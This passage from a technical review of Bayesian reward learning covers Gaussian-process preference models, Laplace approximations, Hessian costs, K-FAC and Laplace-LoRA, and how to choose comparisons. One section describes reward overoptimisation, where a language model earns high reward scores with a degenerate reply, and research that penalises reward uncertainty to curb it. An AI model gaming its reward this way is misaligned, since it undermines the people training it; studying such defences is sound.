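Finding the peak and evaluating p(answers) both involve linear algebra with n × n matrices. The usual method, a Cholesky factorisation, takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations. The Gaussian kernel gives every pair of options some covariance, so K has no zeros, and it doesn't help much that C is mostly zeros when n is large. Storing K takes n² numbers. Doubling the number of options therefore multiplies the time by eight and the memory by four.

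Chu and Ghahramani count this scaling as an advantage, because n is the number of distinct options and the number of comparisons can be much larger. They tested this on 201 documents that experts had graded for relevance to a search query, training on between 100 and 1,000 pairs. The computing time of a support vector machine, which treats each pair as a separate training example, grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.2. The Gaussian process's computing time barely changed as the number of pairs grew, and its accuracy was similar to the support vector machine's. It made significantly fewer errors than the support vector machine on three of five other datasets.

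Reward learning usually lacks this advantage. If the annotator sees two new replies in every comparison, N comparisons involve 2N options, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. *RewardUQ*'s largest training set has about 273,000 comparisons, which could involve up to 546,000 replies. Storing K for that many replies would take about 2.4 terabytes at eight bytes per number. The Hessian of a linear reward with 4,096 features takes 134 megabytes, regardless of the number of comparisons.

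Writing the posterior in terms of the N margins saves some work, because the matrix to factorise is then N × N. This cuts the work by a factor of eight when every option is new, but the growth is still cubic. A query loop refits after every answer, so if each refit starts from scratch, the total work over N answers grows as the fourth power of N.

### A robot that learns mini-golf

These models suited robotics because a person can answer only a few dozen questions, which keeps the matrices small. Earlier methods for choosing questions had mostly assumed a linear reward. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) instead used a Gaussian process to let a robot choose which pairs of trajectories to show a person. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the preferences unchanged, so Bıyık and colleagues' kernel removes this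 ambiguity by fixing the reward at zero for one arbitrary reference point.

Bıyık and colleagues chose the Laplace approximation for its speed over expectation propagation, which they described as more accurate but slower. Expectation propagation replaces each answer's factor in the posterior with a Gaussian and revises these factors one at a time until they are consistent with one another. The evidence for its accuracy came from classification. Kuss and Rasmussen, in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, found it superior to Laplace and surprisingly close to a sophisticated sampling method. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, concluded that it is almost always the right choice unless computing time is very limited. These findings are relevant to comparisons too, because *A unified framework for closed-form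 nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) notes that preference learning with a Gaussian process is equivalent to classification with a transformed kernel, in which each pair counts as one item. A robot may well have little computing time when a person is waiting for the next question, but Bıyık and colleagues did not test how much accuracy they lost by using Laplace.

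The first experiments used simulated people. In one task, a car responds to another car cutting in front of it, and the reward depends on four measurements such as speed and distance to the other car. In the other, a robot hits a falling capsule towards baskets. The simulated person's true reward was either linear or quadratic, and each experiment ran five times with up to 200 questions. With a quadratic reward, the Gaussian process predicted preferences better than the linear model, whose results varied widely between runs. With a linear reward, the linear model learned faster, though the Gaussian process eventually matched it.

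Choosing questions actively also worked better than choosing them at random, but this result depended on the test set. Most random trajectories are dull, such as one in which a car barely moves, so the researchers selected a varied set for testing. They warn that keeping too many trajectories in that set can make random questions look just as good, because the dull ones then dominate both training and testing.

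In the user study, ten people taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each user privately gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and it wasn't given the targets' locations. Each user answered 15 questions for each method, plus five random questions used to test the predictions. The users then rated the best shot each method had found.

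| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

Both advantages of the first method were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the prediction test had only 50 answers, five from each of ten users, so 74% against 62% is 37 correct answers against 31. The ratings show a clearer difference, but the task was hard for a linear reward, which is always highest at an extreme speed and angle and so can never favour a target in the middle. The study supports using a flexible reward when people may prefer something in the middle, and it shows that 15 well-chosen questions can be enough when there are only two inputs. Bıyık and colleagues list high-dimensional inputs as a limitation, and someone still has to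 design the features that go into the kernel.

### The exact posterior is skewed

The Laplace approximation is avoidable with a probit likelihood. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020) prove in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* that the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, which generalises the Gaussian process to allow asymmetric distributions.

Under the probit model, the annotator prefers A to B when A's noisy reward is higher, so each answer means that the difference between the two noisy rewards, a Gaussian variable called the noisy margin, is positive. The posterior is therefore the Gaussian prior conditioned on every noisy margin being positive. It can be sampled by drawing the noisy margins from a Gaussian truncated at zero, then drawing the rewards given those margins, which is ordinary Gaussian regression. This argument relies on Gaussian noise,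 so it doesn't cover the logistic likelihood of Bradley-Terry.

With only two comparisons, the exact means have a simple formula. The margin between one sentence and none has an exact mean of 0.56, while Laplace gives 0.50. For one sentence against three, the exact mean is 0.92 and Laplace gives 0.78. Laplace underestimates both means, as it did for the linear reward after unanimous answers. Its standard deviations are closer to the exact values, at 0.74 compared with 0.75 for the first margin and 0.99 compared with 1.02 for the second.

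The error can be much larger. Benavoli and colleagues generated seven comparisons from a wavy function of one variable and used the same kernel settings for both posteriors. The Laplace approximation heavily underestimated the mean at one point near the function's maximum. As the loop continued, the skewness of the marginal distributions reached −1.3, about twice the largest magnitude in the earlier linear-reward example.

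This affected which comparisons each method would choose. Both methods favoured the option with the highest plausible reward. Their first choice was the same, but on the next the exact posterior led to a point very near the maximum, while Laplace led to the edge of the search range. Over 20 repetitions with random starting comparisons, the exact method always did better on average. It also did better on six standard test functions with one to six inputs, under every rule tested for choosing the next comparison. The exact method also ran faster on a laptop, so at this scale Laplace didn't have the speed advantage that usually justifies it.

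In the one-variable example, the simulated annotator always preferred the truly better option. Contradictory answers from real annotators would reduce the skew, as one dissenting answer did for the linear reward. The exact method also scales no better, because it factorises a matrix with one row per comparison, which again takes cubic time and quadratic memory. It still relies on an approximation to choose the kernel settings. This step needs the probability that all the noisy margins are positive together, which becomes infeasible to compute for many comparisons, so Benavoli and colleagues replace it with a lower bound calculated from random groups of 30 comparisons.

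Skew Gaussian processes have since found some use, but they have not replaced ordinary Gaussian processes. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026), for example, lists them among recent developments but leaves extending its method to them to future work.

### How the error reaches a prediction

Menn and colleagues trace how the Laplace error in the fitted rewards affects predictions for new options. Let δ be the exact posterior mean of the compared options' rewards minus the MAP estimate. Whatever shape the posterior has, the mean prediction for a new option is k*ᵀK⁻¹ times the mean rewards of the compared options. The exact and Laplace predictions therefore differ by exactly k*ᵀK⁻¹δ. For a two-sentence warning, the exact mean is 0.26 and the Laplace mean is 0.24, a difference of 0.02.

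Their lemma applies the same reasoning to the slope and curvature of the reward as the option changes, with derivatives of the kernel values in place of k*. This curvature is that of the reward surface and is separate from the matrix H. Predicted curvature can be more sensitive to δ than predicted slope because it uses the kernel's second derivatives. For the Gaussian kernel, those grow in proportion to κ, so the sensitivity can be greater when the reward varies quickly. The lemma doesn't bound δ, so it doesn't show whether the predictions are good enough to use. Menn and colleagues treat that as a question for experiments.

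They built an optimiser, PrefSQP, that uses the predicted slope and curvature to decide which way to move. On standard test functions with 6 to 64 inputs and noisy simulated answers, it consistently beat GIPBO, their method that uses slopes alone. The curvature predictions were therefore useful despite the error, at least with simulated answers.

PrefSQP uses only the posterior means for this direction. An existing version for numerical scores also accounts for uncertainty, but Menn and colleagues decided against this because the Laplace approximation limits how accurate the covariances can be, and poor covariances could undermine the safeguards that depend on them. They add that the simpler version already works well with numerical scores. Their choice is reasonable, but the lemma concerns only means, and they do not report how inaccurate the covariances were. In the small example above,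 the covariances were more accurate than the means. The accuracy of the covariances matters more in a query loop that needs them to find informative comparisons.

GIPBO does use the covariance, picking each comparison to reduce its uncertainty about the slope, which is slow. In ordinary Gaussian-process regression on numerical scores, the covariance doesn't depend on the scores observed, so the effect of a new observation on it can be calculated in advance. With comparisons, C depends on the answer, so GIPBO has to refit the model twice for every candidate, once for each possible answer, with a new Cholesky factorisation each time. On a test function with 32 inputs and a limit of 320 steps, this took an average of 15,556 seconds (more than four hours), compared with 12 seconds for a version that picked its comparisons at random.

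## What the Hessian of a neural reward model costs, and how to make it smaller

The computation for a Gaussian process grows with the number of comparisons, but for a neural reward model it grows mainly with the number of parameters p, because the Hessian has a row and a column for each parameter. The Hessian in the two-feature example had four entries, while the Hessian of a reward model with 8 billion parameters has 64 billion billion, far too many to store. A Laplace approximation for a large network therefore has to cover fewer parameters, replace the Hessian with something simpler, or both.

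### Four costs

Forming H takes a pass over all the comparisons, because each one adds a term. Storing it means keeping p² numbers. Factorising it to compute variances from H⁻¹ takes about p³/3 multiply-adds. H describes the curvature at one setting of the parameters, so it must be recomputed whenever further training changes the model.

The next table shows the storage and factorisation costs, using 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each.

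| Parameters | Where this number occurs | Storage for H | Multiply-adds to factorise H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Cercola and colleagues' final layer | 1 MB | 4 × 10⁷ |
| 4,096 | A final layer on LLaMA 7B | 67 MB | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 6 million | Small trainable adapters on Llama 2 7B | 144 TB | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 70 million | A very small language model | 20 PB | 1 × 10²³ |
| 8 billion | A mid-sized reward model | 256 EB | 2 × 10²⁹ |

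H is symmetric, so storing only half of it would halve these sizes, which doesn't help much in the last three rows. At 6 million parameters, storage is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. A processor that sustained 10¹⁴ multiply-adds a second could factorise the matrix in about eight days, but the matrix takes up 144 terabytes, far more than the processor's memory could hold. At 70 million parameters, the factorisation alone would take 36 years.

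If only the weights of a linear reward change, updating the Hessian just requires a new weight cᵢ for each comparison, because the feature differences stay the same. If the whole network changes, every term has to be recomputed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports that several other methods, including a Laplace approximation, are slower than its own mainly because they relearn from all the data after each answer.

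### Why a neural Hessian can give negative variances

For a linear reward, H is always positive definite, so its inverse is a valid covariance matrix. A network doesn't have this guarantee. Write jᵢ for the gradient of comparison i's margin, which lists how fast the margin changes with each parameter, and ∇²mᵢ for the margin's matrix of second derivatives. Differentiating the loss twice gives

H = λI + ∑ cᵢ jᵢjᵢᵀ − ∑ (1 − σ(mᵢ)) ∇²mᵢ.

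The first two terms have the same form as the Hessian of a linear reward, with jᵢ in place of the feature difference xᵢ. The third term is zero for a linear reward, because the margin is then linear in the weights. In a network it can be positive in some directions and negative in others.

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose a reply's reward is u × v if it names the current president and 0 otherwise, so that the first layer multiplies its input by u and the second multiplies the result by v. Take the same three comparisons as before, in which the annotator prefers the reply with the correct name, and λ = 1. The margin is m = uv, its gradient is (v, u), and its second derivatives are [0, 1; 1, 0]. If training stops early, at u = v = 0.3, the Hessian and its inverse are

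H = [1.07, −1.37; −1.37, 1.07] and H⁻¹ = [−1.47, −1.88; −1.88, −1.47].

The inverse gives each weight a variance of −1.47, which is impossible. This happens because H is indefinite, meaning the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Here it curves downwards when both weights grow together. A Gaussian can't describe the posterior around such a point, because the density increases as the weights move away from it in that direction.

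At an exact minimum the loss can't curve downwards in any direction. If training continues to the minimum at u = v = 0.83, H is positive definite. But engineers rarely train a large network to an exact minimum, so Cercola and colleagues list a possibly indefinite Hessian among the obstacles to using the Laplace approximation in RLHF.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The usual solution is to drop the third term. What remains is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (plus the prior's λI), written G here:

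G = λI + ∑ cᵢ jᵢjᵢᵀ.

None of the cᵢ can be negative, so G is positive definite for any parameter values, even if training stopped early. At u = v = 0.3, G is [1.07, 0.07; 0.07, 1.07], which gives each weight a variance of 0.94.

G is also the exact Hessian of the simpler model we get by replacing each margin with its tangent at the fitted parameters. This model has a linear reward whose feature difference is the gradient jᵢ, so the earlier formulas apply, including the margin variance v = jᵀG⁻¹j for a new pair with gradient j. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021), a review and software library for neural Laplace approximations, recommends making predictions with this linearised model too. Running the original network with parameters sampled from the Gaussian can work poorly, because the Gaussian comes from the linearised model.

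There is a statistical reason to drop the third term. Each comparison contributes to it in proportion to the gap between the observed answer and the predicted probability. If the predicted probabilities are right, these gaps average to zero over many answers, because surprising answers offset expected ones. For the Bradley-Terry model, G without the prior therefore equals the Fisher information, which is the average curvature under answers the model itself would generate.

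Some software instead uses the "empirical Fisher", which gives each comparison the weight (1 − σ(mᵢ))², where mᵢ is the chosen reply's reward minus the rejected one's. Unlike cᵢ, this weight depends on which reply was chosen. When the two rewards differ by 3, cᵢ is 0.045 either way, but the empirical Fisher weight is 0.002 if the higher-reward reply was chosen and 0.91 if the lower-reward one was. Daxberger and colleagues found on image classification that the empirical Fisher was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while the Gauss-Newton matrix tended to do better on familiar ones.

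The gaps don't cancel in the two-weight example, because all three answers agreed. The table below compares the variance of the margin at the minimum with the exact posterior variance, found by numerical integration. The next subsections explain the reductions in its last two rows.

| Method | Variance of the margin |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.23 |
| Full Hessian | 1.50 |
| Gauss-Newton, both weights | 0.72 |
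| Gauss-Newton, diagonal only | 0.95 |
| Last layer only | 0.47 |

The Gauss-Newton variance is valid but much too small here, while the full Hessian's variance is too large, though by less. The diagonal version gives a variance closer to the exact value than the Gauss-Newton matrix over both weights does, but only because ignoring the correlation happens to offset part of the Gauss-Newton error. Three unanimous answers make this a hard test, but a query loop also starts with few answers.

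### Products in place of a matrix

It is possible to multiply H by a vector without ever forming H. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, and automatic differentiation can compute it directly. For the Gauss-Newton matrix the steps are simple:

Gv = λv + ∑ cᵢ jᵢ (jᵢ·v).

For each comparison, a forward pass computes jᵢ·v, the rate at which the margin changes in the direction v. The software multiplies this rate by cᵢ, and a backward pass multiplies the result by jᵢ. In the two-weight example with both weights at 0.3, the direction v = (1, 0) gives j·v = 0.3. Multiplying by c = 0.2495 gives 0.075, and multiplying that by j gives (0.022, 0.022). Summing over the three comparisons gives (0.067, 0.067), and adding λv gives (1.067, 0.067), the first column of G.

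Each product takes only a few times as much computation as one gradient, and memory for a few vectors of length p. *laplax* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025), a library for the JAX programming framework, builds all its curvature calculations from such products. But one product gives the curvature in only one direction, and a covariance needs much more. To form the full matrix, *laplax* computes one product for each of the p columns of the identity matrix. If one product over the whole dataset took an hour, 6 million of them would take nearly 700 years.

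We can compute the variance of a single margin without forming the full matrix, by solving Ga = j for a and then taking v = j·a. Conjugate gradients, a standard iterative solver, does this with one matrix-vector product with G per step. The number of steps depends on how widely the curvature varies between directions, and we have to run the solver again for each new pair. Scoring 1,000 candidate comparisons at 50 steps each would take 50,000 passes over the data. Stopping early saves time, but it understates the uncertainty if the solver starts from zero, because the variance estimate then approaches the right answer from below.

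When there are only a few comparisons, all the calculations can use a much smaller matrix. With N comparisons, the data term of G has rank at most N, meaning that the data inform at most N independent directions. An N × N matrix is therefore enough, exactly as for a Gaussian process with kernel j·j′/λ. For 60 comparisons and 6 million parameters, storing the 60 gradients takes 1.4 gigabytes, and factorising a 60 × 60 matrix gives the same variances as the 144-terabyte matrix. As with a Gaussian process, computation time grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, so this only works for small datasets.

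### Keeping only the last layer

Most reward models end in a linear layer, often called the head, which turns the network's features into one number. Last-layer Laplace treats the rest of the network as known and applies the linear-reward calculation to the head. It keeps every correlation between the head's weights. Because the margin is linear in those weights, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the exact Hessian, so a negative variance can't occur.

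Forming H takes very little computation once the features exist. With 4,096 features, each comparison adds a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix to H, which takes about 17 million multiply-adds. For 64,000 comparisons, the total is about 10¹². Factorising H adds about 2%. A processor running at 10¹⁴ multiply-adds a second would finish in about a hundredth of a second.

Computing the features takes far longer. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiply-adds for each token (a word or part of a word). If each of the 128,000 replies, together with its prompt, has 500 tokens, computing the features takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ multiply-adds, or 75 minutes on the same processor. A developer who trains only the head can do this once and store the feature differences in about a gigabyte. If training also changes the rest of the network, the developer has to recompute the features before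 each refresh.

A Laplace approximation can be slow to compute even when it covers only a small final layer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) applied one to the last layer of a robot-control model with 550 million parameters, keeping only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. The calculation took about five hours for each saved version of the model in each round, on a consumer graphics card. That layer predicts a whole robot action rather than a single reward, so its curvature is more complicated, which may partly explain the time. Training a second copy of the model took less time, and disagreement between the two copies was a much better predictor of whether the robot would succeed.

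Daxberger and colleagues recommend applying Laplace to only the last layer by default when a network is already trained. In their image-classification tests, this usually did better than applying it to all the weights, which tended to make the model fit the data less well. The last-layer version also added almost nothing to training or prediction time. On images unlike the training data, it reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence from 76% to 69%. But given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the classifier was more confident about the familiar one about 92% of the time, with or without Laplace. Choosing comparisons depends on ranking candidates correctly, so lowering confidence overall may not improve the choices much.

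*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another use for the head's posterior. During reinforcement learning, a reply's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of a group of replies to the same prompt. Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Averaging the advantage over the posterior leaves it unchanged, because it is linear in the head's weights, but the posterior can also give the probability that the advantage has the wrong sign. The paper's main method computes how far the weights would have to move to reverse the sign, treating all directions alike. Measuring that distance with H is more informative, because H counts movement more heavily in directions that the comparisons constrain more tightly.

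### What the last layer leaves out

Treating the features as known ignores the possibility that the network has learned the wrong ones. Suppose its features encode that a reply names a president, but not which president. The replies "Jacob Zuma" and "Cyril Ramaphosa" then have identical features, so their difference x is 0. The margin and its variance, xᵀH⁻¹x, are both exactly zero, even before any answers arrive. The posterior therefore puts all its probability on a tie, and a query loop that selects pairs with uncertain margins would never select this one. Real features rarely match exactly, but the variance is still small when they nearly match.

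For the same Gauss-Newton matrix and prior, restricting Laplace to the last layer cannot increase a margin's variance. In the two-weight example, fixing u reduces the variance from 0.72 to 0.47. The missing uncertainty may be small when a large language model already supplies good features and the head only weighs them. It is likely to matter more when the network has to learn new features from the comparisons. The last-layer posterior does not show which case applies.

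A related method, the subnetwork Laplace approximation, selects parameters from anywhere in the network and keeps the full covariance between them. Daxberger and colleagues describe a version that estimates each parameter's variance separately, then selects the parameters with the largest variances. A parameter that the data don't constrain keeps its full prior variance, so this rule tends to select it even if it has little effect on the reward.

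### Simplifying the matrix

Another approach is to cover many parameters but keep only part of the matrix. The simplest version keeps just the diagonal. It has p entries, which take 24 megabytes for 6 million parameters and 32 gigabytes for 8 billion, and inverting it takes one division per parameter. For a reward model, one backward pass per comparison gives jᵢ, and summing cᵢ times the squared entries of jᵢ over all comparisons gives the diagonal exactly. *laplax* instead calculates the diagonal from matrix-vector products, one per parameter, which may be slow even when the diagonal is small enough to store.

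The diagonal discards every correlation, including the one the PRISM answer created between the two weights. MacKay advised against the diagonal for neural networks in 1992. Daxberger and colleagues also advise against it, because it did significantly worse than the Kronecker-factored version in their tests.

Kronecker-factored curvature, or K-FAC, keeps correlations within each layer and drops those between layers. When a layer with weight matrix W receives an input a, and g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product gaᵀ. The layer's part of the Fisher matrix is the average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ), where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. K-FAC replaces the average of these products with the product of two averages:

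average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ) ≈ (average of aaᵀ) ⊗ (average of ggᵀ).

The Kronecker factorization would be exact if the inputs and the gradients were independent. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full matrix would take 1.1 petabytes, while the two factors together take 134 megabytes. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the product of the two inverses, so the largest matrix to invert is 4,096 × 4,096.

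Adding the prior's λI breaks this structure. A common shortcut is to add √λ to the diagonal of each factor, but this also adds unwanted terms, and Daxberger and colleagues warn that it can be crude. Computing the eigenvectors of both factors instead makes it possible to include the prior exactly.

Comparisons cause a further difficulty. The gradient of a margin is the gradient of one reply's reward minus the gradient of the other's, so it is a difference of outer products, and usually can't be written as a single one. The cross terms between the two replies matter because they remove whatever the replies have in common. Suppose both replies include a warning and only one has the correct name, so their features are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The true contribution to H is proportional to

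(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ = [1, 0; 0, 0].

Without the cross terms it would be

(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ = [1, 1; 1, 2].

With the three comparisons used earlier, this would reduce the variance of the warning's weight from 1 to 0.50, even though they contain no information about warnings. Software designed for ordinary classification therefore needs checking before use on preference data.

Low-rank approximations keep the k directions in which the data term has the most curvature and use only the prior in the others. They store k vectors of length p, which take 2.4 gigabytes for k = 100 and 6 million parameters. The Lanczos algorithm usually finds these directions with somewhat more than k matrix-vector products. Because the approximation ignores the smaller curvature that the data add in the other directions, it can overstate a variance but never understate it, provided the k directions are accurate.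 This error is safer than that of the last-layer approximation when the goal is to avoid false confidence, but in a query loop it can result in annotators getting questions that earlier answers have partly settled.

Weber and colleagues provide diagonal and low-rank versions, but had not yet added K-FAC. They compare the versions on a small network that learns a sine wave from noisy points. The next table gives the negative log-likelihood of test data (lower is better) for two tuning methods. The first chooses the prior precision from a grid to maximise the Laplace estimate of the evidence. The second uses gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood to choose both the prior precision and the noise level.

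| Curvature | Tuned on the evidence | Tuned on the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, last layer | 1.53 | 0.45 |
| Full matrix, all layers | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Low-rank, all layers | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal, all layers | 0.77 | 2.58 |

The diagonal version is best in one column and worst by far in the other, and the last-layer version does the reverse. Weber and colleagues present this as a demonstration of their software, not a thorough comparison, but it shows that the tuning can matter more than the choice of matrix. All these figures use the linearised model. With the full matrix over all layers, sampling weights and running the original network instead raised the two scores to 4.30 and 3.44.

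### Laplace over adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to fine-tune a large model with little memory. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction beside it:

W = W₀ + BA.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so together they have 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. A Laplace approximation over these weights can represent uncertainty about features throughout the network, which a last-layer approximation can't.

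Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) introduced this method as Laplace-LoRA in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. Adapters on Llama 2 7B have about 6 million weights, so even their Hessian is far too large to store. Laplace-LoRA applies K-FAC to A and B separately. For each, one factor is only 8 × 8, but the other is 4,096 × 4,096, as large as the frozen weight matrix. Storing the larger factor in full would undo LoRA's memory saving, so the method keeps a low-rank version and never forms the full one.

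On six question-answering tasks, mostly with fewer than 10,000 training examples, the method increased memory use by 1–5%. Total time rose by 2–14%, but Yang and colleagues computed the curvature ten times during each run. They estimate that computing it once would add about 1%.

Predictions take more compute than with a last-layer approximation, which needs only the features from a forward pass. The variance of a margin depends on j, the margin's gradient with respect to the adapter weights, so each new pair needs a backward pass through the model. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises Laplace-LoRA for this, and for the memory that its factors still take. In a query loop, every candidate comparison would need that backward pass.

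The two-weight network is a tiny LoRA adapter, with A = u and B = v. As in real adapters, doubling u and halving v leaves the reward unchanged, so parameter settings that fit the data equally well lie along a curve. The prior density is highest at the middle of this curve, but a Gaussian can't follow the curve because it spreads only along straight lines. The linearised model avoids part of this problem, because small moves along the curve don't change its margin.

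Yang and colleagues also compared Laplace over all the adapters with Laplace over only those in the output layer. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. With the prior tuned on the evidence, covering all the adapters gave clearly lower error. On a small version of Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the error was 31% after ordinary fine-tuning, 23% with Laplace over the output-layer adapters, and 2% with Laplace over all the adapters.

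Much of this advantage disappeared when the prior was tuned on a held-out 20% of the training data instead. The errors on Winogrande were then 12% for the output layer and 8% for all the adapters, and the output-layer version had the lower error on three of the six tasks. Covering all the adapters still gave a slightly better likelihood on every task. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single tuned number, was also competitive. The second experiment used different saved models and less training data, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a developer with spare labelled data can get much of the benefit from a smaller set of parameters. Using only the diagonal of the Hessian didn't improve calibration consistently.

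### A Bayesian reward model in 2024

The first Laplace-LoRA experiments used questions with known answers. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a reward model to reduce overoptimisation, in which a language model gets high reward scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. In one example, a language model was asked for a company that gives back to its community and replied with repeated phrases about ensuring "quality and quality". The reward model scored this reply 7.1, while a larger model used as the standard scored it −0.9.

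That larger model, a version of LLaMA 7B trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of replies in place of the annotator. The researchers trained a small reward model on these labels, using rank-8 adapters on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. They then applied Laplace-LoRA and subtracted a penalty of either k standard deviations or k times the variance from each reply's reward.

The researchers tested both reward models with best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. With larger n, the system is more likely to find a reply whose reward is too high because of an error in the reward model. The researchers generated 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and scored every reply with both reward models. They could estimate the result for any smaller n without generating more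 replies, by calculating how often each reply would have the highest reward in a random group of n. At n = 12,500 there is only one such group per prompt, so the estimate is based on only 1,000 selected replies.

With the ordinary reward model, the larger model's score for the chosen replies rose, then fell as n became very large. The uncertainty penalty reduced this overoptimisation. The variance and standard-deviation penalties performed similarly for k between 1 and 10, though the variance penalty may have been slightly better. At larger values of k, the standard-deviation penalty lost more performance. An ensemble of reward models also did much better than a single model, and adding Laplace-LoRA to the ensemble improved it further. Yang and colleagues show these results only as curves of normalised scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

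One limitation of the experiment is that the reward model was fitted without the Gaussian prior that the Laplace approximation assumes, since the training settings list a weight decay of zero. The Gaussian is therefore centred on a point that isn't the posterior's peak, and the Taylor expansion keeps a gradient term that should be zero. This is common practice, and *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, also describes Laplace-LoRA as centring its Gaussian on the fit without a prior. The Gauss-Newton matrix still gives a valid covariance, but the result is less faithful to the posterior than a standard Laplace approximation.

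The penalty also uses the variance of each reply's own reward, so it can include uncertainty shared by all replies to the prompt, which would cancel in the margin between two replies. For the ensemble, Yang and colleagues assume that the members' errors are independent, so averaging n models with equal variances divides the variance by n. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors, which would make the penalty too small.

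According to the paper's conclusion, the method also works in RLHF, where it achieves the highest score from the larger model without the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model. The paper reports no results for this claim. Its evidence is for best-of-n sampling with simulated preferences and a reward model less than 1% the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. The earlier timings on Llama 2 7B show that the calculation is practical at a larger scale, but they don't show that the method still helps there.

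Later work has mostly looked for other ways to represent uncertainty in adapters and rewards. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites both of Yang and colleagues' papers as motivation, but replaces the Laplace approximation with a network that infers a distribution over rewards from a few example preferences in its input. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a distribution over the adapter weights during training, on models with up to 30 billion parameters. It finds that calibration improves most when the test data differ from the training data, and reports that methods applied after training, as Laplace-LoRA is, remain effective when the difference is small. It leaves RLHF to future work. *RewardUQ* notes that researchers typically apply the Laplace approximation to only part of a reward model, such as a linear head or a LoRA adapter.

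## Choosing the next comparison from the posterior

The query loop uses an acquisition function to score the candidate pairs, and different functions can give the highest scores to very different pairs, even with the same posterior. The earlier two-feature example illustrates this. After the three comparisons in which only one reply had the correct name, the weight on the correct name has a mean of 0.880 and a variance of 0.617. The weight on the warning still has its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1.

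Suppose the annotator could see any of four pairs next:

- The name pair: only one reply has the correct name, so x = (1, 0).
- The warning pair: only one reply has a warning, so x = (0, 1).
- The spelling pair: both replies name the correct president, but one misspells the name. If a misspelt name scores 0.9 on the first feature, then x = (0.1, 0).
- The PRISM pair: one reply has both the correct name and a warning, and the other has neither, so x = (1, 1).

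### Predictive entropy and disagreement

The simplest score for a candidate pair is the entropy of the predicted answer, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), where p is the fitted win probability. Entropy is highest at p = 50%, so the highest-scoring pair is the one with the smallest fitted margin. Computing the score requires only the MAP estimate, not the full posterior.

The opposite rule picks the pair with the largest fitted margin. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) test both rules on language-model replies in *Reviving The Classics*. They point out that choosing large-margin pairs makes some sense if the aim is to find very good replies, because such a pair usually contains one. But the annotator's answer is then easy to predict, so it provides little information.

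A third approach draws several sets of weights from the posterior and measures how often they predict different winners. If q is the posterior probability that the margin is positive, two draws predict different winners with probability 2q(1 − q).

The next table lists entropy and disagreement for the four pairs. The last column gives the information gain, which is the expected reduction in posterior entropy from learning the answer, calculated with a formula derived below.

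| Pair | Predicted win probability | Entropy of the answer (nats) | Chance that two draws disagree | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, (1, 0) | 71% | 0.605 | 23% | 0.060 |
| Warning, (0, 1) | 50% | 0.693 | 50% | 0.112 |
| Spelling, (0.1, 0) | 52% | 0.692 | 23% | 0.0008 |
| PRISM, (1, 1) | 71% | 0.605 | 37% | 0.144 |

Entropy ranks the spelling pair above the name pair, even though the answer would give about 78 times less information. The two replies in the spelling pair are so similar that the prediction stays near 50% for any plausible weight on the name, so almost all of that entropy is label noise. Entropy also gives the name pair and the PRISM pair the same score, because it doesn't account for the extra uncertainty about the warning.

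Scoring pairs by disagreement about the winner ignores the size of the margin. Shrinking x from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0) shrinks the margin under every draw but never changes its sign, so the name pair and the spelling pair get the same score. Scoring them by the variance of the win probability across the posterior fixes this, giving 0.024 for the name pair and 0.0004 for the spelling pair.

### Information gain

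Computing information gain directly would mean updating the posterior twice for every candidate, as GIPBO does. The earlier split of an answer's entropy into information and label noise avoids this. If h(p) is the entropy of an answer with win probability p, then

gain = h(average of p) − average of h(p),

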